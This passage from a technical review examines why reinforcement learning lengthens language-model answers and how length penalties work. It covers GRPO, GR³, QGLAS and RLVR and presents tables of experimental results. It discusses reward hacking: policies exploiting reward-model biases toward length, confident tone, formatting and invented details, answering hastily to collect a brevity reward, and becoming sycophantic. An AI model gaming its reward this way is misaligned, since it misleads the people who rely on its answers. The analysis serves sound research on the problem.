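The most recent work covers tasks such as creative writing, where no simple correctness test can show that a short answer is good enough. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, argue that length penalties can disturb what the policy learns about quality. Suppose an answer earns 0.52 in a GRPO group that averages 0.50. If bonuses for short answers raise the average to 0.53 and this answer gets no bonus, it falls below the average, and training discourages it despite its above-average quality.

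Weng and colleagues tested GR³, Li and colleagues' method of rescaling rewards by length, on stored answers. With graded rewards, GR³ reversed the direction of reinforcement for 11.7% of answers. When they converted the same rewards to pass or fail, it did so for 0.3%.

Their own method, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), first uses quality alone to choose which answers to reinforce. It then gives a bonus to those shorter than the average reinforced answer. The bonus is larger when the reinforced answers have similar rewards, so brevity matters most when they differ little in quality.

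The table gives results for Qwen3-4B after 1,000 training steps with the same learned reward model. The token counts include the model's reasoning. IFBench tests whether answers follow precise instructions. GPT-4.1 judged the creative writing and the answers to the hard prompts.

| Training | Mean tokens | IFBench | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,792 | 29.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 20.5 |
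| Quality reward only | 4,207 | 26.9 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 32.0 |
| QGLAS, weakest setting | 3,629 | 26.6 | 20.9 | 52.6 | 33.4 |
| QGLAS, main setting | 2,845 | 26.0 | 20.4 | 50.5 | 32.3 |
| GR³, weakest setting | 3,477 | 26.0 | 20.1 | 48.0 | 31.4 |
| GR³, similar length to main QGLAS | 2,824 | 25.1 | 17.1 | 45.5 | 29.2 |

QGLAS cut length by about a third while barely lowering the average score, so many of the tokens must have been unnecessary. Only creative writing improved beyond the quality-only run. Its gain of 4.4 points at the weakest setting is several times the usual variation between training runs. Both runs used the same reward model, so better information about quality can't explain the gain. It may come from effort that had gone into length, or GPT-4.1 may give tighter stories higher scores.

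Weng and colleagues switched off GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, so it can't have caused any diversion here. A limited number of training steps may still have been a constraint.

IFBench is a better test of diversion. The score fell during quality-only training as the answers grew longer, as we would expect if length had displaced attention to instructions, but shortening the answers didn't restore it. On the larger GLM-4.7-Flash, the score fell from 53.0 to 40.1 with the quality reward alone, and was 39.0 with QGLAS.

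Changing what the reward measured did restore instruction following. When Weng and colleagues replaced the learned reward model with a language model that graded answers against a rubric, Qwen3-4B scored 33.1 on IFBench, above its original 29.2. Its answers still averaged 4,125 tokens, so the gain came from the different reward and hardly depended on length. But creative writing reached only 28.9 with the rubric, versus 48.2 with the learned reward model.

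The results for GR³ are less favourable than those Li and colleagues reported. Quality-only training lengthened answers by only 11% here but at least doubled them in Li and colleagues' work, so GR³ had less waste to remove. GR³ also lost some quality by disturbing the training signal. When Weng and colleagues cancelled the updates whose direction GR³ had reversed, the share of the quality gain retained rose from 75.5% to 86.8%, at about the same length. A fall in quality under a length penalty therefore doesn't prove that the missing words were useful.

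### Do finer rewards shorten answers?

The last of the five predictions was that measuring content better would also shorten answers, even if the reward for length stayed the same. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) come close to testing this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained a small model to answer questions from supplied passages, using three reward models. One checks each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, another checks each sentence for factual errors, and the third scores the whole answer for completeness.

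They then removed one reward at a time. In the table, relevance and factuality are each the share of segments where the corresponding reward model found no error, and completeness is an average score.

| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
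| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

The full method doesn't shorten answers compared with the starting model. Adding the relevance reward to the other two shortens them from 179 to 102, while adding the factuality reward lengthens them from 78 to 102. So measuring content better can shorten or lengthen answers, depending on which aspect is measured.

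The reward rules explain much of this. The relevance reward model gives +1 for each segment without an error and −1 for each segment with one, so it penalizes padding. The factuality reward follows the same rule, with a weight of 0.5. Roughly three quarters of the starting model's sentences contain no factual error, so an additional sentence would earn about 0.25 on average, which makes the factuality reward partly a reward for length. The experiment never held the reward for length constant, so it can't show that better measurement shifted effort away from length.

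Wu and colleagues also compared the full method with ordinary preference training, but did not report how long the latter's answers were. The full method produced more factual and more complete answers. Human judges preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of 200 examples and those from ordinary preference training in 24.5%, a difference that could be chance. The completeness reward model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.2% for the general preference model on its own task. A less noisy reward therefore explains the improvement at least as well as effort freed from lengthening answers.

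The experiment contains a clear case of displacement, but length didn't cause it. When the policy was trained for relevance and completeness with no reward for factuality, relevance rose sharply and factuality fell below its starting level. The policy had learned to answer directly without drawing on the passages, and its answers became shorter and contained more made-up facts.

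## When length is penalised, does the pressure move to another cheap feature?

A reward model that overvalues length probably overvalues other things too, such as a confident tone or a bulleted list. If a developer penalises length, the policy may get its reward through one of these instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Multitask theory similarly predicts that a worker with limited time who is paid less for one task will spend more time on other paid tasks.

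### A length penalty under GRPO

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on general prompts. The reward was the score from a recent open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus p points for every 100 tokens. They set p to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four copies at each setting. Each copy trained for 600 steps, with answers capped at 256 tokens.

They then asked each model 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Following a protocol from *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), each model gave a single response containing a guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Another language model judged whether the guess matched the reference answer.

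| | Starting model | p = 0 | p = 4 | p = 8 | 95% interval at p = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length on chat prompts (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 | 161–179 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82–0.85 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.29–0.52 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.62–0.69 |
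| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Correct answers abandoned when a user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.54–0.66 |

With the larger penalty, the model became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right, though its MMLU accuracy stayed about the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so preference training alone didn't cause these changes. Sycophancy (last row), the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, didn't change significantly.

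Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence, but overconfidence grew mostly because accuracy fell. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and higher confidence accounted for only 0.04 of that 0.19 increase.

The interval for accuracy at p = 8 is also very wide. With 1,000 questions, sampling error for a single run would be about 3 points either way, so most of the width must come from differences in accuracy between the four copies. The experiment covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

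### Why did the model change?

Reward models are known to favour features other than length, which gives the substitution account some support. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in five high-quality reward models. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited in that paper, found that reward models scored otherwise identical answers higher when the answers stated higher confidence.

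However, the same reward model scored the unpenalised runs, where confidence didn't rise. Lamparth and colleagues also didn't directly test whether the trained policy relied more on confidence for its reward.

The policy may instead have cut its hedges because they use tokens. Models tend to write more when they are uncertain, because they qualify and elaborate. A length penalty would then make answers sound more confident even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores. This could explain a more assertive manner, but not why the model got more questions wrong. It also doesn't directly explain the higher stated probabilities, since "90%" takes no fewer tokens than "80%".

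Shorter answers may also have left the model too little room to work out the right one. Perhaps the starting model sometimes recalled a few facts before guessing, and the penalty taught it to guess at once. This would not affect MMLU, which asks for a single letter. But a trivia guess with a probability also takes only a few words. The length of the models' TriviaQA responses would help settle this, but the table only gives lengths for ordinary chat prompts.

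The models may also have refused more often. Lamparth and colleagues didn't count refusals, but they consider an increase unlikely, partly because the judge compared guesses with reference answers. Such a judge would mark a refusal as wrong, so the comparison doesn't rule out an increase.

### Does multitask theory predict this?

A length penalty frees effort for other features only up to a point. A small penalty makes length less rewarding, which leaves more of the KL budget for other features. If the penalty is large enough to reward brevity, shortening the answers uses up KL as well.

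The earlier worked example shows the difference. Its reward model weights length at 3, confidence at 2 and quality at 1, and each feature has a variance of 1. The third column holds KL at 7 and assumes that the features are uncorrelated. The fourth holds β at 1 and assumes a correlation of −0.2 between length and confidence.

| Penalty on length | Remaining weight on length | Rise in confidence: fixed KL, no correlation | Rise in confidence: fixed β, correlation −0.2 |
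|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.35 | 2.00 |
| 6 | −3 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

If a length penalty makes answers more confident by freeing effort that had gone into length, confidence should be highest when the penalty just cancels the reward for length. If confidence rises because confident answers tend to be short, it should keep rising as the penalty grows past that point.

In the GRPO experiment, the penalty and the reward for length roughly cancelled at p = 4, where answers ended at 188 tokens, close to the original 192. Competition for a budget predicts the largest rise in confidence near that setting. Instead, confidence was highest and accuracy lowest at p = 8, as we would expect from correlations between the features. The intervals at the two settings overlap, so this is only modest evidence against the budget explanation.

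The number of training updates may still have been a binding budget. If a penalty of 4 cancelled the reward for length, a penalty of 8 left a net penalty of 0.04 per token. With the β of 0.02 that Lamparth and colleagues used, the exact solution would multiply an answer's odds by e², or about 7.4, for each one-token reduction in length. Answers ended only 22 tokens shorter than at the start, so training probably stopped well before reaching that solution.

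Even so, a budget can't explain why accuracy fell below its starting level. Training without the penalty hadn't improved TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty had no gain to displace. Brevity must have harmed accuracy more directly. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, length and accuracy would be complements, so discouraging one also reduces the other. The multitask model allows for this, but so does any account in which longer answers tend to be more accurate, with or without a budget.

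### When brevity is the safer reward

Training that also rewards correctness provides a clearer case of diversion. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. Qwen3-4B solved 22.0% of problems within four attempts when they added the two rewards together, and 58.1% when they rewarded brevity only in correct answers.

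Lack of room for a correct answer doesn't seem to be the main reason. In one example, a smaller model could earn the brevity reward with any answer under 200 tokens. It gave a wrong answer of 8 tokens when trained on the sum of the rewards, but a correct answer within the limit when trained with the conditional brevity reward.

The paper explains this with a model in which the policy chooses between two kinds of answer. Suppose a hasty answer is always short and is correct 10% of the time, while a careful answer is short 10% of the time and correct 91% of the time. If an answer earns one point for being short and one for being correct, the hasty answer earns 1.10 on average and the careful one 1.01. The paper proves that, in an idealised version of GRPO without a KL penalty, the policy ends up always choosing the hasty answer, even if it starts mostly careful.

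The policy can give only one answer at a time, so the two kinds of answer compete for a shared resource, probability. Training shifts probability toward the kind whose reward is easier to get, much as multitask theory predicts. The theory's usual difficulty, a task that the principal can't measure, is absent here because the training measured correctness directly.

A lower weight on brevity would help in this example. With a weight w, the hasty answer scores w + 0.1 and the careful one 0.91 + 0.1w, so the hasty answer scores higher only if w is above 0.9. The threshold is lower for problems the model solves less often. In the paper's experiments, reducing the weight delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. A threshold like this might also explain why TriviaQA accuracy changed little at p = 4 and fell unevenly at p = 8.

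### How to tell the explanations apart

One test of the hedging explanation would train the policy on the length penalty alone, with no reward model. If stated confidence rose as much as before, a reward for confidence wouldn't be needed to explain the increase. A second test would keep the penalty but remove the reward model's preference for confident answers. If confidence then stopped rising, the substitution account would be much more convincing.

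Researchers could test for a budget by trying several length penalties around the point where the reward for length disappears, then comparing the resulting policies both at the same β and at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n selection is an easier way to run this test because it fixes the KL divergence.

Finally, researchers could require every trained model to write the same number of tokens before its trivia guess. If the loss of accuracy disappeared, the penalised models probably had too few tokens to work out the answer.

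### Removed or relocated?

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections such as a length penalty by whether they change the trained policy's true quality and whether they change any of its other spurious features. A feature is spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once the other features are held fixed.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
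|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

They put the GRPO runs at p = 8 in the bottom right cell. But the definition of bias substitution counts any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease, and a correlation is enough to cause one. Bias substitution in this sense therefore doesn't show that the policy had limited effort and diverted it to another feature.

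Their main theorem states that no benchmark that scores a reward model on a fixed set of answers can distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and varies only the reference policy.

If the correction in the worked example removes a weight of 3 on length, with β = 1, quality and confidence each change by −3 times their correlation with length in the reference policy's answers.

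| Correlation of length with quality | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.9 | 0 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.9 | +0.6 | Contaminated success |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.9 | +0.6 | Harmful substitution |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | Overcorrection |

The benchmark gives the same score in all four cases because its answers don't come from the policy. This matters because developers often use such benchmarks to decide whether a correction has worked.

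These benchmarks can still be informative despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study of ten reward models by Wen and colleagues. In that study, accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-n selection worked and 0.61 with how well PPO worked, but reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

A second theorem shows that an evaluator can identify the outcome if they have answers from the policies trained before and after the correction, the true quality of those answers, and a full list of spurious features. This result follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, nobody has a perfect measure of quality or a complete list, so an evaluator can at best rule out substitution among the features they measured.

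### A correction that passed its own test

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested post-hoc reward calibration, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025. It fits a smooth curve to reward as a function of length and subtracts the curve from the scores. In the original work, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed benchmark, by 2.93 points across 33 reward models. Policies trained on the calibrated rewards also had length-controlled win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher.

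The re-test used the five reward models and the sets of 64 answers per prompt described earlier. Each reward model selected its highest-scoring answer with and without the calibration. Across the pooled AlpacaEval answers, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. The results were much worse among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones compared during selection. The win rates below compare the answers chosen after calibration with those chosen before it.

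| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation with length, before → after | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | 71.9% → 71.3% |
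| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | 65.8% → 66.2% |

After calibration, three of the reward models went from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones on AlpacaEval. On GSM8K maths problems, all five favoured longer answers after calibration, and the four newer ones correlated more strongly with length than before.

Differences between prompts could explain both results. Suppose length doesn't affect a reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt, but answers to prompts that need 100 more tokens tend to score 1 point higher. The fitted curve then rises by 0.01 per token, and subtracting it penalises long answers to every prompt. On maths problems, harder questions may get longer answers and lower scores. The curve would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would reward length.

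Fein and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing long and short answers to the same prompt. They find the direction in the reward model's internal features that separates the two, and remove it. This brought the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval closer to zero for all five models. The edited models' choices beat the original models' choices in four cases, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%, and lost in the fifth, at 46.2%. All five differences from 50% were statistically significant.

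The re-test is good evidence that developers should measure length bias within prompts. It provides little evidence about whether the pressure moves to another feature, because Lamparth and colleagues did not measure confidence or any other spurious feature of the chosen answers. The losses in win rate were also small, and the researchers used one calibration setting without tuning it.

### Shorter answers and flattery

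A length penalty could also increase sycophancy if flattering answers tend to be short. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Another model labelled whether each answer endorsed what the poster had done.

Among answers to the same post, endorsing answers were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). This seems plausible, since telling someone they were wrong usually takes some explanation. The models were also asked separately for a simple verdict on who was at fault, and those verdicts had no reliable link with the length of the written answers.

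So a length penalty might make endorsement more common because endorsing takes fewer words, even if the model has no effort budget. The GRPO experiment didn't test this prediction, because it measured whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, which is a different kind of sycophancy.

The relationship between length and sycophancy also isn't consistent. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning a model to be warmer made it more sycophantic and shortened its answers from 877 to 734 characters. But in another study they cite, a policy trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward long answers also became more sycophantic. In that case, removing the reward for length might have reduced sycophancy.

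### Other reported cases

Reward models have exploitable features other than length. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found strong preferences for lists, bold text, links and emojis among human judges, GPT-4 and leading reward models. Best-of-n selection and an online form of DPO both exploited these preferences easily. A separate audit of the Skywork model from the GRPO experiment rewrote answers without changing their length. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favoured 10 that a stronger judge disliked, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details.

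It is much harder to find studies showing that a policy uses such features more after a length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues report that Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three models with PPO and a length penalty and saw over-cautious refusals late in training. But the evidence consists of examples, without a comparison to refusals from an unpenalised policy.

The effect is better documented in image classification. Researchers found in 2023 that stopping a classifier from relying on one misleading cue could make it rely more on another. Substitution can therefore happen without preference training or a KL penalty. It is less clear how often it happens in language models.

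We can't answer that question from Lamparth and colleagues' survey of 30 papers on correcting reward models. Five of the papers show quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the re-test above. Twelve report improvements without adequately measuring other spurious features, and the other 13 don't isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. None measured confidence in the trained policy's answers. The survey therefore shows that researchers rarely check for substitution, but we can't infer from it that substitution is common.

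*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) compared training with and without a length penalty for a model that reasons before it answers. Without the penalty, the answers grew rapidly while the reasoning stayed about the same length. With the penalty, the reasoning grew too, and the answers were shorter than without it. The penalty seems to have moved effort from the answer to the reasoning, which may be useful, although longer reasoning isn't necessarily better.

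Other studies found little sign of harm. In one surveyed by Lamparth and colleagues, a reward model trained to ignore spurious features led to shorter answers under DPO. Under best-of-n selection, it raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. In the GR³ runs by Li and colleagues, chat scores rose while length stayed almost flat for the larger model. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) removed features linked to reward gaming, including verbosity, and kept the model's capabilities within 3% of the original. But stable capabilities are weak evidence against substitution, because MMLU accuracy also held steady in the GRPO experiment while confidence rose.

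## Why do answers also lengthen when only correctness is rewarded?

Answers can also grow longer in training without a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses questions with known answers, usually in mathematics or programming. A program checks each answer and awards 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This score doesn't directly reward length, yet outputs often grow, mostly in the reasoning before the final answer.

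Answers don't always lengthen when only correctness is rewarded. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the median length fell for two models trained this way, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. Some of their early answers were repetitive or reached the token limit before a conclusion, so the models could get more reward by writing shorter answers.

### Reasoning that raises accuracy

In the best-known case, the extra length seems to have been useful. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through RLVR alone. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a hard American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% while its reasoning grew steadily longer. Longer reasoning lets a model try a second method or catch a mistake.

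Two measures can rise together during training without one causing the other. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected on its own work more often than its base model, but these reflections didn't necessarily go with higher accuracy.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) gives a better idea of how much extra tokens help. It describes a trillion-parameter model that learned in its last stage of training to reason at three levels of effort. The last two columns show its accuracy on two sets of competition problems.

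| Mode | Mean tokens | AIME 2026 | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

Between the low and medium modes, scores on both tests rise by nearly 4 points per extra thousand tokens. Between medium and high, they rise by about 0.05 points per thousand on AIME and 0.3 on HMMT. The modes differ in training as well as length, so these rates are rough, but the first few thousand tokens clearly raise scores far more than the last ten thousand.

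### A flaw in the loss

Liu and colleagues found another cause in GRPO itself. Leaving out the clipping rule, GRPO changes the policy in the direction that increases

average over the group of (Aᵢ/|oᵢ|) · Σₜ log π(token t of answer i).

Aᵢ is the answer's advantage (its normalised reward in GRPO), and |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing Aᵢ by |oᵢ| gives each token of a longer answer a smaller share of the advantage.

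Suppose a group contains two right answers and two wrong ones. Each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, training pushes down each token of the short one with a weight of 0.01 and each token of the long one with a weight of 0.001.

Suppose these two answers began identically and made the same mistake, after which one stopped and the other carried on. If both choices were equally likely, training discourages stopping ten times as strongly as it discourages carrying on, so carrying on becomes more likely even though the long answer was no better. If training had weighted both choices equally, the two effects would have cancelled.

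The effect is reversed for right answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that GRPO favours shorter outputs when trained only on right answers and longer ones when trained only on wrong answers. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the two effects would cancel on average if length were unrelated to correctness and the policy couldn't detect its own errors. The flaw should therefore mainly lengthen wrong answers.

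The experiment by Liu and colleagues fits this. They trained a small Qwen model on maths questions with GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, that omits the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. With both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, they kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, and wrong answers ended up much shorter under Dr. GRPO. Because the correction removed both divisions at once, we can't attribute the whole difference to the division by length. But the results suggest that dividing by length contributes to the later growth and isn't needed for the early growth.

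The flaw is also older than GRPO. PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but all five open-source PPO programs that Liu and colleagues checked did.

*Ring-Zero* seems to contradict them. Its first training stage weighted every token equally. The second divided by each answer's length, and the paper credits this change with preventing uncontrolled growth. But the second stage also dropped the KL penalty and started from a different model, so those changes may be responsible instead. Both reports could still be right. Dividing by length limits the influence of very long answers, whether they are right or wrong. That would slow growth where the longest answers tend to be right, but it would also slow the correction of excess length where they tend to be wrong.

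### No price on tokens

The third cause is that the policy doesn't pay for what it writes. Let p(L) be the chance that an answer of L tokens is right, and let c be a charge per token. The reward p(L) − cL is highest where

p′(L) = c.

Without a length penalty, using more tokens increases the policy's expected reward as long as they raise accuracy at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom's agent stops working when the extra pay no longer makes up for the extra effort, but in RLVR the developer pays for the computation. Many developers also leave out the KL penalty, which in preference training discourages large changes in length at least slightly.

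On the AIME figures above, the medium mode would be the best of the three under any length penalty between 0.05 and 3.8 points per thousand tokens. With no penalty, the high mode is best, scoring 0.6 points more than the medium mode but using more than twice as many tokens.

The lack of a length penalty explains why useless growth in length doesn't stop, but not why it starts. When the policy always answers a question correctly, every reward in the group is 1 and every advantage is zero, so the question gives GRPO no training signal. Yet when Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, tracked questions that a model could already solve when training began, its answers still grew longer on both training and test questions.

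Wu and colleagues also counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a new stretch of reasoning. These became more common on both easy and hard questions, and answers to the hard ones lengthened more. They conclude that the model learns to reconsider its work on hard questions, where it helps, and carries the habit over to easy ones. The word counts can't prove this, but it is plausible because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

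Li and colleagues' training runs show a similar pattern. After plain GRPO on maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 25% more tokens on MATH500, a fairly easy test, and its accuracy stayed at 92.1%. On AIME 2024, its answers became 16% shorter and its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 57.1%. Training cut answers off at 16,384 tokens, which probably explains the difference. This limit heavily penalizes overlong answers to hard problems, but the model rarely comes near it on easy ones.

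### Length as an input

In the diversion account of preference training, the reward model rewards length itself, whereas RLVR rewards only correctness. Under RLVR, a model uses tokens to reach a correct answer, as a worker paid a fixed sum for each solved problem uses hours. If she takes longer because there is no penalty for extra time, she isn't diverting effort from one task to another.

So growth in length isn't evidence of effort diversion by itself, since it also occurs where length earns nothing.

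The multitask account can explain some of this lengthening if brevity is treated as a second task, which the developer values but doesn't reward. This reverses the original claim, because quality is now the rewarded task and brevity the neglected one. The theory would then predict that the policy neglects brevity in favour of correctness. That is a reasonable description of the high mode in *Ring-Zero*, which uses a great many tokens to improve accuracy a little. It doesn't describe the extra tokens on easy questions, which don't improve accuracy at all.

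### How much of this happens in preference training?

*λ-GRPO* (2025) presents the long answers from preference training and from GRPO as one "length bias". The causes may overlap, but a reward model that scores long answers higher is a separate problem from a loss that divides by length.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the effect of the reward from the other causes. The team trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same PPO settings, no KL penalty and 5,000 prompts each, and varied only the prompts and the reward. Their loss weights all tokens equally, which avoids the flaw that Liu and colleagues identified. The table gives the median number of tokens per answer on two sets of chat prompts.

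| Training prompts | Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 668 | 613 |
| Maths | Answer checker | 434–440 | 734 |
| Maths | Reward model | 400 | 698 |
| Half maths, half chat | Reward model | 665 | 892 |
| Chat | Reward model | 729 | 970 |

On maths prompts, the reward model led to slightly shorter answers than the checker did. On questions from many academic subjects, it led to longer ones, with a median of 528 tokens on AlpacaEval against 434–440 for the checker. The reward model's effect on length therefore depends on the prompts. Open-ended questions leave more room than competition problems for additions that a reward model may score highly.

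Training on maths with a checker lengthened Arena-Hard answers about a third as much as training on chat with a reward model did, and it did not lengthen AlpacaEval answers. This suggests causes unrelated to a preference for length account for at most a modest part of the growth in this experiment. The estimate is uncertain because the starting model had not yet learned to hold a conversation, and a quarter of its Arena-Hard answers hit the token limit. The checker also can't be used on the chat prompts, because they have no reference answers.

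The chat-trained model scored 79.2% on MATH500, up from 71.6% before training and close to the 79.8% scored by the model trained on maths with a checker. Learning to write longer chat answers therefore did not displace general reasoning ability.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which language models graded answers to legal and financial questions. Average length grew from about 1,900 tokens on the legal questions and about 2,400 on the financial ones to about 4,900 on both, whichever model did the grading. There was no effective KL penalty, so extra tokens again went unpenalized, but the graders may also have scored long answers higher. In a separate set of experiments on health questions, one model's answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one, and its score fell below its starting level.

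### Putting a price on tokens

A charge for length can show whether the extra tokens were useful. If answers get shorter and accuracy holds, the policy didn't need them.

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward. Like the separate reward for brevity described earlier, it can give a short wrong answer a higher reward than a long right one. At a penalty of 0.0005 per token, for example, a right answer of 3,000 tokens gets −0.5 and a wrong one of 200 tokens gets −0.1. Li and colleagues report that subtracting a penalty lowered the task reward at every strength they tried, because the policy rapidly shortened its answers.

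Their own method, GR³, instead multiplies the reward by the factor given earlier, which shrinks as an answer grows relative to its group's average. With α = 0.33, the setting for mathematics, and a group average of 1,600 tokens, the right answer gets 0.62 and the wrong one gets 0, however short it is. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when rewards are only 0 or 1, this is equivalent to penalizing only right answers for their length. The multiplication matters more in chat, where rewards are graded and no clear line separates right from wrong.

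Comparing an answer's length with the group's average reduces the penalty for extra tokens on hard questions. If answers average 2,000 tokens, going 1,000 over the average lowers the reward for a right answer by 0.08. If they average 10,000, the same excess lowers it by 0.02. A fixed penalty or limit can't adjust in this way. *The Halt Vector* (2026) found that correct answers from one model took about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones, and calculated that a single token limit would leave about half of the problems with no useful training signal. But in training, a uniform penalty worked better than any of the paper's limits for individual problems, though it saved only 6% of tokens and lowered accuracy by a point.

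GR³ did much better in the runs by Li and colleagues. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Accuracy, GRPO → GR³ | Tokens, GRPO → GR³ | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 57.1% → 60.1% | 11,079 → 7,923 | 28% |
| AIME 2025 | 44.7% → 46.9% | 12,540 → 8,582 | 32% |
| AMC 2023 | 90.3% → 93.0% | 7,256 → 3,090 | 57% |
| MATH500 | 92.1% → 94.0% | 5,006 → 1,764 | 65% |

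Li and colleagues claim that their method saves over 40% of tokens on AIME 2025 while improving accuracy. That figure compares the trained model with its starting point, and even then only the 1.5-billion-parameter model passes 40%, at 48%, while the 7-billion-parameter model saves 39%. Savings relative to plain GRPO measure waste better, and they are largest on the easier tests. The method did nearly as well on programming, where the larger model saved 32% and 56% of tokens on two tests and lost less than a point on each. In preference training, as described earlier, the method prevented most of the growth in the length of chat answers without lowering their scores.

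By this test, much of the reasoning on easy problems was unnecessary. But the GRPO model may still have needed those tokens, because GR³ produced a different model, which may have learned to reason more efficiently. Cutting the GRPO model's own answers short would show how many of its tokens it needed.

Li and colleagues also varied the price for the smaller model:

| α | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
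|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain GRPO) | 39.6% | 13,054 | 85.6% | 7,138 |
| 0.10 | 43.2% | 10,759 | 88.2% | 3,419 |
| 0.20 | 45.1% | 10,174 | 88.9% | 2,838 |
| 0.33 | 45.2% | 8,381 | 89.3% | 2,214 |
| 0.50 | 40.5% | 7,923 | 87.1% | 1,705 |
| 1.00 | 34.9% | 6,316 | 83.0% | 848 |

As the penalty per token increases, accuracy rises and then falls. The rise is a problem for one of the tests proposed earlier, which counted better content under a larger length penalty as evidence of diversion. Here content improved even though training had never rewarded length. The token limit may again be responsible, since answers that exceed it during training receive no reward and shorter answers finish more often. Li and colleagues also drop groups in which every answer is right, which could help training for reasons unrelated to length. If content improves under a larger length penalty in preference training,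 that is therefore weaker evidence for the multitask account than it first appeared.

### When shorter answers are worse

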